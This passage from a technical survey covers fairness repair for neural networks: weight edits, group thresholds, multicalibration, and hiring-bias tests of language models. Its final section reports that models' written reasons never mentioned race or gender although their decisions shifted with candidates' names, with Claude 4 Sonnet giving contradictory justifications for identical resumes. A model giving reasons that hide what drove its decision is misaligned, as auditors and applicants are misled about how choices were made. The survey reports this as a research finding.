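| FairArachne, which considers it only in the search | 7 / 23 / 2 | 4 / 26 / 2 |

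FairFLRep produced fairer networks than Arachne but usually less accurate ones. Another method, FairMOON, chooses neurons by how often they are active when the network makes mistakes, then uses FairFLRep's search. FairFLRep produced fairer networks than FairMOON in 15 comparisons and less fair ones in 4, three of which involved the same network on FairFace.

The failures were mostly on measures of selection rates. On these measures, Arachne did well for CelebA, where the original networks were already fairly balanced, and FairArachne did well for LFW. On the tabular data, FairFLRep usually achieved the smallest gaps in true and false positive rates, while FairMOON was competitive on the difference in selection rates for COMPAS and Adult. The best repair on one measure may therefore not be the best on another, even for the same dataset.

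Openja and colleagues conclude that both localization and search need to consider fairness. The evidence is strong for the search, because FairFLRep and Arachne differ so much, but weak for localization, because replacing FairFLRep's localization with Arachne's made no clear difference in 23 of 32 comparisons. Openja and colleagues also didn't test fair localization with a search that ignores fairness, so their experiments can't show what fair localization achieves by itself. The weak evidence for localization fits the earlier findings on language models, where localization often failed to predict which edits would work.

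### Freezing, retraining and switching off neurons

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, summarize four other methods that work on selected neurons, and Openja and colleagues describe a fifth, FairNeuron:

| Method | How it chooses neurons | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Builds a causal model of how neurons affect the output | Searches for new values with a particle swarm |
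| RUNNER | Compares activations for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute | Retrains them by gradient descent |
| IDNN | Makes the same kind of comparison | Freezes their outputs |
| FairNeuron | Looks for neurons that contribute to biased predictions | Retrains them against a second, adversarial network |
| NeuFair | Runs simulated annealing, a randomized search | Switches them off |

Freezing or switching off a neuron is simple, but it removes any useful work the neuron did. Retraining keeps the neuron but needs a loss function that reflects the bias. FairNeuron also needs a second network, and it was designed for simple networks that process tables. NeuFair is the only one of the five methods that Ma and colleagues describe as targeting group fairness with statistical guarantees.

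*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, SHARPEN. It ranks layers and then neurons by approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a result among the components that produced it. The published algorithm compares each neuron's credit in a faulty network with its credit in a clean version of the same network. This works for a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker has planted, because the network existed before the attack, but a biased network usually has no unbiased version to compare it with.

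SHARPEN finds new values by drawing a batch of random changes, ranking them, and shifting its sampling toward the better ones while learning which weights need to change together. Unlike FairFLRep's search, it minimizes a weighted sum that includes unfairness, lost accuracy, and the size of the change. Across five tests on census and credit data, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by an average of 78.05% with a 1.84% drop in accuracy, compared with 68.36% and 3.97% for IDNN. The meaning of the unfairness percentages is unclear because Sun and colleagues define unfairness as a difference between the groups' predictions but also say they focus on individuals who differ only in a sensitive attribute.

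SHARPEN's localization does outperform random selection of neurons. For racial bias on the census data, changing the top-ranked neurons reduced unfairness by 90.80%, compared with 36.36% for random neurons and 16.67% for the lowest-ranked ones. In the same kind of test on a backdoor, changing random neurons removed only 0.51% of the fault. Bias may therefore be spread more widely through a network than a backdoor is, which would explain why changing even poorly chosen neurons reduces it somewhat. However, this evidence comes from one sensitive attribute in one network.

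### ProF: reasoning about everyone who is similar

All these methods evaluate a repair by its results on particular people, so they can miss untested cases. ProF, which Ma and colleagues released in May 2026, instead proves that a repaired network treats whole sets of people consistently. It addresses individual fairness, the property that flip tests check.

For a person $x$, let $S(x)$ be the set of possible people who match $x$ in every non-sensitive attribute. If age is the sensitive attribute, $S(x)$ contains a version of $x$ at every age. A looser definition also allows small differences in the other attributes, such as one working hour per week. ProF has to ensure that the network gives everyone in $S(x)$ the same decision.

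The paper illustrates the problem with a tiny network. It has a sensitive input $x_1$ between 0 and 8 and another input $x_2$, which the looser definition allows to vary between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 6x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - 6x_2)$$

and the output is $y = 1 - 0.1h_1 - 0.1h_2$. The decision is yes if $y \ge 0$. For the input (4, 0), both neurons equal 4 and $y$ = 0.2, a yes. For (8, 1), the neurons equal 14 and 2 and $y$ = −0.6, a no. These two inputs count as similar, so the network is unfair to this person.

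**Interval bounds.** Because $S(x)$ contains infinitely many inputs here, ProF calculates a range for each neuron instead of testing pairs. The expression $x_1 + 6x_2$ ranges from 0 − 6 = −6 to 8 + 6 = 14. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 14, and so does $h_2$. The output therefore lies between 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 and 1.

These bounds are safe but too wide. An output of −1.8 would require both neurons to equal 14 at once, but $h_1$ reaches 14 only when $x_2$ = 1 and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ = −1. The lowest output any real input can produce is −0.6.

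ProF first retrains every layer except the last so that similar people produce more similar inputs to the last layer. For each person in the repair set, it adds up the widths of the neurons' ranges and divides the sum by its original value. In the example, the total width is 14 + 14 = 28. Gradient descent can minimize this ratio because the ranges change smoothly with the weights. To preserve accuracy, ProF also minimizes the ordinary error on a small sample of labeled training data. If this step narrowed both ranges in the example to between 0 and 7, the lower bound on the output would rise from −1.8 to −0.4.

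In practice, ProF runs 200 rounds of this retraining. Some width normally remains, so this step alone guarantees nothing.

**Repairing the last layer.** ProF then looks for the smallest change to the last layer that gives everyone in $S(x)$ the same decision. It could require this for every combination of values within the neurons' ranges, but those include impossible combinations such as $h_1 = h_2 = 14$. ProF therefore uses bounds that keep track of the inputs. In the example:

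$$h_1 \le 0.7(x_1 + 6x_2) + 4.2, \qquad h_2 \le 0.7(x_1 - 6x_2) + 4.2$$

Adding the two makes $x_2$ cancel out, so $h_1 + h_2 \le 1.4x_1 + 8.4 \le 19.6$. A decision of yes for everyone then requires both output weights to be at least −1/19.6 ≈ −0.051. The same calculation for each kind of bound gives:

| Bounds used | Largest possible $h_1 + h_2$ | New output weights | Change in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
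| Separate ranges | 28 | −0.036 | 0.064 |
| Bounds that track the inputs | 19.6 | −0.051 | 0.049 |
| Exact values | 16 | −0.0625 | 0.0375 |

Tighter bounds allow a smaller change to the weights, which should do less damage to other predictions. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, repairs with tighter bounds were more accurate than repairs with separate ranges.

With a real network and many people to satisfy at once, ProF hands the problem to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers:

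$$\min\ \|\Delta W\|_1 + |\Delta b| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_i \ge -M(1 - Z_i), \quad U_i < M Z_i, \quad Z_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ are the changes to the last layer's weights and constant term. For each person $i$ in the repair set, $L_i$ and $U_i$ are the lower and upper bounds on the output over everyone similar to $i$, and $M$ is a very large number. The solver sets each $Z_i$ to 0 or 1. If $Z_i = 1$, the conditions force the lower bound to be at least zero, so everyone similar to $i$ gets a yes. If $Z_i = 0$, they force the upper bound below zero, so everyone similar to $i$ gets a no.

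One difficulty is that the network computes its output by multiplying the new weights by the neurons' values, and both are unknown, so the problem isn't linear. ProF removes this product using linear programming duality. The solver looks for multiples of the known inequalities that add up to a bound on the output, as in the sum that made $x_2$ cancel out, instead of searching for the neurons' worst values. The multipliers are new unknowns, but the solver never has to multiply them by the new weights.

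### What ProF achieved and what it guarantees

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks trained on the Adult, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing datasets, using a repair set of 100 people each time. They measured, in nine settings with a single sensitive attribute, the share of people in the full dataset who would get a different decision if that attribute changed. The strongest competing method was GRFT, which retrains the network on pairs of similar people who get different decisions.

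| Average over nine settings | Before repair | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair inputs in the repair set | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Unfair inputs in the full dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Unfair inputs in a random sample of possible inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | – | 3.32 | 2.27 |

On the full datasets, this is an improvement of 95.93% for ProF and 71.44% for GRFT. The nine original shares listed in the paper average 10.06%, which would make the improvements about 95.7% and 70.0%. Two age settings, on COMPAS and Adult, account for almost three quarters of the original unfairness, so the average depends mostly on them. ProF's weakest result was for race on Adult, where it cut the share from 4.15% to 1.48% while GRFT cut it to 0.64%.

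When four testing tools actively searched for violations, they found on average between 5% and 16% as many in networks repaired with ProF as in the originals. For GRFT, the figures were 37% to 63%. When used to repair bias on two sensitive attributes at once, ProF reduced the share of unfair inputs from 26.26% to 1.85%.

ProF eliminated every violation that any test could find on the German credit data, but it may have done so by producing networks that approve everyone. Accuracy was 69.67% after both the repair for sex and the repair for age. The dataset contains 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones, so a network that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time and have no violations. Ma and colleagues report accuracy but not approval rates, so their results can't rule this out.

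The guarantee permits this outcome because it doesn't require decisions to be correct. It requires only that, for each person in the repair set, the network gives the same decision to everyone in that person's $S(x)$. Setting all the last layer's weights to zero always satisfies the conditions, and only the preference for small changes and the labeled data in the first step discourage this solution. The proof doesn't cover people outside the repair set, so the evidence for them is the measured improvement.

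The guarantee also doesn't cover equal group rates. A hiring network with no input for group membership already satisfies ProF's requirement for everyone, just as it would pass a flip test, so ProF would leave the equal opportunity gap in the running example at 0.20. Ma and colleagues did not measure group gaps, so their experiments can't show whether ProF tends to shrink them when the network does use group membership.

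### What weight repair costs

Every method in this section needs access to the weights. Savani and colleagues recommend post-processing when the weights are unavailable or computing time is short. Simple repairs of the output can also give competitive results, so having access to the weights is not enough reason to change them.

Most of the methods also need a repair set with both group labels and true outcomes. ProF needs less labeled data because its fairness condition doesn't use true outcomes. Its repair set had 100 people, plus 100 to 500 labeled examples to preserve accuracy. But like a flip test, ProF needs the sensitive attribute to be an input it can vary, so it suits tabular data better than photographs.

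Computing time varies widely between methods, though it is small compared with training a large model. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, GRFT took about 1 second per repair, ProF 18 seconds and CARE 244 seconds. Network size affects some methods more than others. When Sun and colleagues removed backdoors from VGG16, a large image network, SHARPEN took about 3 minutes and CARE about 11 hours. ProF's solver could in theory take exponentially long, but the number of yes-or-no unknowns depends on the size of the repair set, not the network. Its developers tested it only on tabular data.

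Repairs that lower accuracy by 2 or 3 points on average can lower it much more in individual cases. When Ma and colleagues repaired the COMPAS network for age, accuracy fell from 73.85% to 70.28% with ProF, to 65.43% with CARE and to 63.24% with GRFT. These figures don't break the loss down by group, so an engineer would still have to check each group's error rates for leveling down.

A repair can also make a network less fair while appearing to succeed. When CARE repaired the COMPAS network for sex bias, the share of unfair inputs fell from 5% to zero in the repair set but rose from 1.80% to 3.19% in the full dataset.

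## Correcting the outputs and leaving the weights alone

An employer that rents its hiring network from a vendor can't use the methods in the previous section, because it never sees the weights. But it receives the scores and decides what to do with them. The simplest repair is to give each group its own threshold.

### Group thresholds and lotteries

Suppose that the employer in the running example selects everyone who scores above 0.5, and that 60 qualified and 105 unqualified applicants from group B score between 0.3 and 0.5. Lowering B's threshold to 0.3 raises its true positive rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and closes the equal opportunity gap. It also raises B's false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.25. Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity needs only one fixed threshold per group if the scores are fine-grained enough.

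Equalized odds is harder. Each threshold gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds produces the group's ROC curve. Both groups have to end up at the same point, but their curves may meet only at the ends, where the employer selects everybody or nobody. Hardt and his co-authors solve this with a lottery. Suppose group A has these rates:

| Threshold for group A | True positive rate | False positive rate |
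|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The employer selects everyone from A who scores above 0.8, rejects everyone below 0.2, and gives each of the 400 people in between a 20% chance of selection. A's true positive rate becomes 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.6, and its false positive rate becomes 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.1. These are B's rates at a threshold of 0.5, so the decisions satisfy equalized odds. But an applicant from A who scores 0.75 now has the same chance as one who scores 0.25.

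The lottery works by making decisions about A as inaccurate as decisions about B. This is called leveling down, and it helps nobody in B. No threshold or lottery can lift a group above its own ROC curve, or above the straight lines that fill in the curve's dents, so the group with the lowest curve limits how accurate decisions can be for every group.

A small tolerance can remove the need for a lottery. If the employer accepts differences of up to 0.05 in the true positive and false positive rates, it could use one stricter threshold for A, with rates of, say, 0.65 and 0.05 respectively.

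| | Original | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Equalized odds within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for A | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.5 | Lottery between 0.2 and 0.8 | One stricter threshold |
| Rule for B | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.5 |
| True positive rate, A / B | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.65 / 0.6 |
| False positive rate, A / B | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.25 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.05 / 0.1 |
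| Wrong decisions out of 2,000 | 340 | 385 | 440 | 390 |

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness constraints, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed that a loan makes money if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the profit earned by using the most profitable threshold for each group, while equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds also made it slightly harder for creditworthy people in every group to get a loan. The researchers see an advantage in the lender bearing the loss, because the lender can reduce it by collecting better data. They recommend adjusting thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

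### What the rule has to know

Adjusting outputs by group requires knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision. An employer may not have that information, may not be allowed to use it, or may have only a photograph. Some methods avoid this requirement. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) includes a version that works from predictions of group and outcome based on the other features. *CAFP* (2026) averages the model's outputs for two queries per person and needs no group label at prediction time. But if the two queries differ only in the group attribute, averaging can't remove a gap that comes from proxies for group.

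The rule also does not depend on why the scores differ. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders. One uses evidence about the borrower along with a feature that reveals race, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which in this example determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups. By construction, both cases have the same joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes, so the same thresholds equalize error rates in both. Those thresholds undo profiling by race in the first case but compensate for a real difference in wealth in the second.

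### Eleven thousand models

Because group thresholds are simple, researchers widely assumed that more elaborate methods would do better. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested that assumption and found two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers had required the threshold method to equalize error rates exactly, while letting other methods equalize them only approximately. They had also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better just because its model was more accurate.

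Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with a linear program that finds the best thresholds, and the best way to randomize between them, for any permitted gap between groups. They solved the second with a step they call unprocessing, which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses each group's threshold for accuracy alone. This shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness constraint.

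They combined four kinds of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with two methods that change the training data and three that change the training. Including the four ordinary models, this gave 20 combinations. For each prediction task, they then did the following:

1. Train 50 versions of each combination with different settings, for 1,000 models in total.
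2. Unprocess all of them and pick the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Adjust that model's thresholds for every permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on fresh test data.

Across 11 such evaluations, researchers trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows. Adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. It also took much less computation. One of the rival training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

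Fairness methods can still be useful during training. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model came from a combination that included one. Cruz and Hardt reason that the method must have produced better scores on those tasks, since unprocessing would otherwise have shown that it hadn't.

Theory gives a reason to expect the overall result. Let $R^*$ be the best possible score, meaning the true probability of a positive outcome given everything the model can observe. Hardt and colleagues proved that thresholds on an imperfect score $\hat R$ can satisfy equalized odds with

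$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{lowest possible loss under equalized odds} + 2\sqrt{2}\, d(\hat R, R^*)$$

Here $d$ is the largest difference between the shares of people that the two scores place above the same threshold, among people in the same group with the same true outcome. A more elaborate method can therefore gain almost nothing when the score is nearly perfect, but the guarantee is weak when the score is poor. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) constructs cases in which correcting a finished model is "highly suboptimal" and concludes that fairness has to be part of training. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such cases in their data, perhaps because gradient boosting gets close to the best possible score on large tabular datasets.

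### Why an earlier comparison favored changing the weights

In 2020, Savani and colleagues had found that changing the weights usually beat post-processing. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Savani and colleagues | Cruz and Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals of post-processing | Changes to a trained network's weights | Changes to the training data or the training |
| Data | Three tables with roughly 10,000 to 48,000 rows, and celebrity photographs | Six tables with 49,000 to 2.3 million rows |
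| Model that post-processing starts from | A given neural network | The most accurate of 1,000 models |
| Permitted gap | 0.05, which only the weight-changing methods could aim for | The same for every method |

In 2020, the last two rows favored changing the weights. A post-processing method could score zero for narrowly missing a limit it hadn't been given. Savani and colleagues could also have compared the accuracy of the unprocessed fine-tuned network with the original's, to check whether the extra training alone had improved the scores.

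Fine-tuning requires group labels only during the repair, but setting a different threshold for each group requires a label for every new person. With photographs, that could mean running a skin-tone classifier on every new face.

The two results are therefore compatible. When the data is a large table and the groups are known, an engineer should first try thresholds on the most accurate model available. It is unclear whether this also holds for images and text, because Cruz and Hardt tested neither, and a deep network's scores may be far enough from the best possible ones that changing the weights can improve them.

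### Newer tests

Few recent experiments address that question directly. *Fair-FLIP* (2025) includes threshold adjustment in its comparisons, using a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) that detects faked faces. But it searches for one threshold shared by all groups, and warns that accuracy may fall significantly. A shared threshold can always close the gap between groups by giving everyone the same answer, so it is a poor substitute for separate thresholds.

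*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* tested post-processing on tabular data and on BiasBios, a set of short biographies labeled with 28 occupations. Methods that train for fairness could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases they couldn't make the gap between groups as small as post-processing did, especially when there were many possible labels. The paper's explanation is that adjusting outputs is a small problem that an algorithm can solve exactly, while training a whole model under a fairness constraint is difficult.

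Combining fairness training with output correction doesn't seem to give the benefits of both. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models for fairness until the gap fell below a set level, then corrected their outputs. On two tabular datasets, the combination generally performed between the two methods used separately.

Adjusting thresholds can also widen the gap between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the threshold method from the Fairlearn toolkit to tabular models in eight evaluations, including lending, health care and education. When the original gap in selection rates was above 0.2, the method reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap was below 0.05, the method increased it in 3 of 4. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because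 a gap near zero has little room to shrink, and errors in fitting the thresholds can easily enlarge it.

All five failures among the large gaps turned into improvements after one of two changes: ignoring very small groups, or fitting the thresholds on data the model hadn't seen in training. A model's scores look better on its training data than on new people, so thresholds fitted on that data can be wrong for everyone else. Engineers should therefore fit thresholds on a separate repair set, as they should when changing the weights.

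Narla also noticed that identical runs gave different results. Fairlearn drew new random numbers each time because nobody had fixed the random seed for that step. Fixing it made the results repeatable, but an applicant could still be rejected only because of which seed was chosen.

### When an audit does produce a repair

An audit is more useful if it identifies whose scores to change, in which direction and by how much, than if it only reports a gap of 0.20. Suppose applicants with a career break get an average score of 0.30, although 45% of them are qualified. The network underestimates this subgroup by 0.15 on average, so an engineer can add 0.15 to the score of everyone in it.

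A predictor is *multiaccurate* if its mean error is at most $\alpha$ on every subgroup in a large collection, including overlapping ones. An engineer can achieve this by repeatedly finding a subgroup with a larger error and shifting the predictor's scores on that subgroup. A short calculation shows that this process eventually ends, even though fixing one subgroup can break another.

Let $S$ be a subgroup containing a share $\gamma$ of the population, and let $\delta$ be its mean error, the average of $Y - R$ among its members. Adding $\delta$ to their scores reduces the average squared error within the subgroup by

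$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-R)^2 \mid S] - \mathbb{E}[(Y-R-\delta)^2 \mid S] = 2\delta\,\mathbb{E}[Y-R \mid S] - \delta^2 = \delta^2$$

Across the whole population, the reduction is $\gamma\delta^2$. The engineer makes a shift only if the error is at least $\alpha$ in size, so every step removes at least $\gamma\alpha^2$. (If a shifted score leaves the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end only brings it closer to the label.) The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so the process ends within

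$$\frac{1}{\gamma\alpha^2}$$

steps. If every subgroup contains at least 5% of the population and $\alpha$ is 0.1, each step removes at least 0.0005, and 2,000 steps are always enough. A network that starts with a squared error of 0.15 needs at most 300. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proved a bound of this form that also allows for sampling error in the estimated means.

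The repaired predictor consists of the original network and a list of corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes software that records each correction as it makes it, then applies the corrections in the same order to the prediction for every new person.

### Repairing a face classifier without group labels

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Multiaccuracy Boost, which needs only the network's scores and a modest set of labeled examples. Instead of checking a list of subgroups, it trains a simple model, the auditor, to predict the network's errors:

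1. Divide people into those the network originally classified as yes and those it classified as no.
2. Train an auditor on each part, and on everyone together, to predict how far each score is from the true label.
3. If none of the auditors' predictions match the real errors well enough to exceed $\alpha$, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the auditor that finds the largest error, lower the scores it considers too high and raise those it considers too low. Then repeat with fresh data.

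The researchers tested this on a deep network they had trained to predict gender from photographs, which was 98.4% accurate on CelebA, its training dataset. The auditor received no information about race, and it used gender only as the label to check predictions against, not to define groups. It worked from a compressed version of each image produced by a separate network. For comparison, the researchers retrained the classifier's last two layers on the same examples, which requires access to the weights.

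| Error rate | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a: women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a: men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LFW+a: Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| PPB: darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| PPB: lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| PPB: everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

PPB is a small dataset balanced by gender and skin tone, and the auditor had only 855 of its images. The largest corrections went to women of all skin tones in the first round and to darker-skinned women in the second. The images that needed the least correction in the first round were all of men in suits, which suggests that the network used suits to recognize men. The audit was thus also useful for diagnosis. Retraining gave better results than Multiaccuracy Boost on the full PPB audit set, but Multiaccuracy Boost could do better when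 labeled examples were very scarce.

Kim and colleagues also prove what they call a do-no-harm guarantee. For every sufficiently large subgroup that the auditor checks,

$$\text{new error rate} \le 3 \times \text{old error rate} + 4\beta$$

where $\beta$ is a tolerance that depends on $\alpha$ and the size of the subgroup. This allows more harm than the name suggests. In the test on 6,880 LFW+a images, the repair corrected about 170 more women but misclassified about 135 more men. The paper gives the overall error after repair as 4.1%, but the separate rates for women and men imply about 4.9%, compared with 5.4% before. Most of the benefit was a transfer of errors from women to men, which narrowed the gap but improved overall accuracy only slightly.

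### Multicalibration

Predictions can be bad even when their mean error is zero. For example, if everyone in a subgroup has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, a predictor that gives half of them a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1 has a mean error of zero. *Multicalibration*, introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, therefore requires scores to be calibrated in every subgroup of a specified collection, not just in each broad group.

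The algorithm is nearly the same. It sorts the members of each subgroup into bins by score, looks for a bin where the average score is wrong, and shifts the scores in that bin. Each shift again reduces the squared error, but by less, because a bin contains fewer people than the whole subgroup. With bins of width $\alpha$, the limit on the number of shifts grows in proportion to $1/(\gamma\alpha^4)$ instead of $1/(\gamma\alpha^2)$. At $\alpha$ = 0.1, the limit is 100 times as high, apart from constant factors. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, but the computing time grows in proportion to the number itself.

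Unlike most fairness repairs, multicalibration reduces accuracy almost not at all, as measured by squared error. Any large changes it makes to a network's scores must be improvements. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that every correction makes the predictor more complex by adding another function to it. The paper also argues that sufficiently large networks can become multicalibrated just by minimizing their loss, in which case an auditor would find little to correct.

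Researchers have begun to test the method on larger models. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies training and correction with incomplete or indirect labels. It finds that models trained on such labels are less well calibrated, which makes the correction especially useful. The experiments cover four tabular datasets, a vision transformer on CelebA, and a BERT language model that classifies online comments.

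### Finding the subgroup is a learning problem

Both repairs depend on an auditor that can find the subgroup with the error. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, explain why this is difficult. In their example, a population is divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier selects only the Black men and white women. It selects half of each race and half of each gender, so an audit of either attribute alone finds no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man.

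With $d$ yes-or-no attributes, there are at least $2^d$ such combinations. The amount of data needed to estimate all their rates accurately grows only roughly in proportion to $d$. The difficulty is computing time, since 40 attributes give about a trillion combinations.

A faster auditor would have to find the worst subgroup without checking each one. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning, which is to find a rule that predicts a label better than a coin flip whenever some rule of a given type can. The label here is the classifier's own decision. In the example, guessing "selected" for Black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. A rule that uses only protected attributes can't beat a coin flip here unless some subgroup's selection rate differs from the average.

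The proof makes this precise for a classifier that selects half of all people. It multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. When this product is $v$, the subgroup or its complement predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least $\tfrac12 + v$. Conversely, any rule with an accuracy of $\tfrac12 + v$ identifies a subgroup whose product is at least $v/2$. For Black men, $v$ is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 62.5%. The same equivalence holds for false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people whose true label is negative. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar result for multicalibration.

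Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple rules such as "Black and female and over 50", so under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast auditor can succeed on every dataset. But engineers train useful classifiers despite similar theorems. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each dataset separately, so if an ordinary learning method can predict the decisions from the protected attributes, it can also audit the classifier. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression this way on crime data with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across the subgroups the regression could find.

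If such an auditor finds a subgroup, researchers can check it directly on new data. If it finds none, a better learning method might still detect one. The repair also corrects errors only in subgroups the auditor can recognize from the features it receives. Kim and colleagues saw this when they gave the auditor the classifier's own internal layers instead of the separately compressed images. On PPB, the error rate for darker-skinned women after repair was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer, compared with 12.5% with the compressed images.

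### Accurate scores can still produce unequal errors

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the limits of calibration with a weather forecast. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if people carry an umbrella whenever the chance is above 50%, they carry one on every dry day in A and on no dry day in B, so the false positive rate is 100% in A and 0% in B.

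Multicalibration can leave a gap in true positive rates between groups of applicants when their base rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this for genetic testing. Tay-Sachs disease is more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and lowering their predicted risk to equalize error rates would make the predictions worse. The researchers accept that equal error rates may be the better goal elsewhere, for example when a group's lower income results from past discrimination. In that case, an engineer could set a separate threshold for each group on the multicalibrated scores.

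Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because the repair treats them as correct. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 applicants from group B are qualified but labeled unqualified. If the network gives them high scores and they share a recognizable feature, the auditor will find a subgroup whose scores are too high relative to its labels, and the repair will lower them. The squared error, measured against those labels, will fall with every step, but fewer qualified people from B will get an interview.

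## Repairing pretrained language models

The repairs described so far are designed for a network that does one job and gives each person one score. A pretrained language model can assess one resume, rank twenty others, summarize an interview and draft a rejection letter, and it may treat groups differently in any of these tasks. An engineer can set group thresholds only when the model answers a fixed question with a number, such as the probability that the next word is "Yes". There is no similar repair for a summary or a letter.

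The form of the question also changes how a model judges people. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested the model MiniMax-M3 on applications for 14 jobs, with and without a required qualification. Removing the qualification lowered the average numerical score for 86% of the jobs, but when the model had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted applicants less often for only 7%. An audit of yes-or-no answers could therefore miss a difference that scores would reveal.

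### Hiring tests with realistic prompts

Bias also depends on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took more than 100 real information technology resumes and changed only the names and pronouns to suggest that the candidate was Black or white and female or male. They asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles.

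In this simple setting, the racial gap in interview rates averaged less than 2 percentage points for all seven models tested. The researchers then kept the instructions against discrimination in the prompt but added the employer's name, the job locations and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The average gap rose from 1.1 to 6.6 points for GPT-4o, from 0.5 to 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 1.1 to 8.9 for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 1.9 to almost 12 for Mistral Small 24B.

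Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the bias, but removing it made little difference. A description of Palantir, with a job in Texas, produced bias in the same direction.

Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer seemed to help at first. The researchers describe the bias as gone, although their appendix still gives an average racial gap of almost 4 points for GPT-4o. They then told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%, and the gap came back, at 4.6 points for GPT-4o, 7.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (They used the older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

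When a model accepts few candidates, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. Under one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of white candidates and 12.6% of Black candidates. The gap is 6.3 points, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.50, far below the four-fifths threshold.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet, given a slightly less selective prompt, changed its decision when the name changed. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the stated grounds that her government experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same resume, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government. Either explanation would look reasonable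 on its own, so an auditor has to compare decisions across many such pairs.

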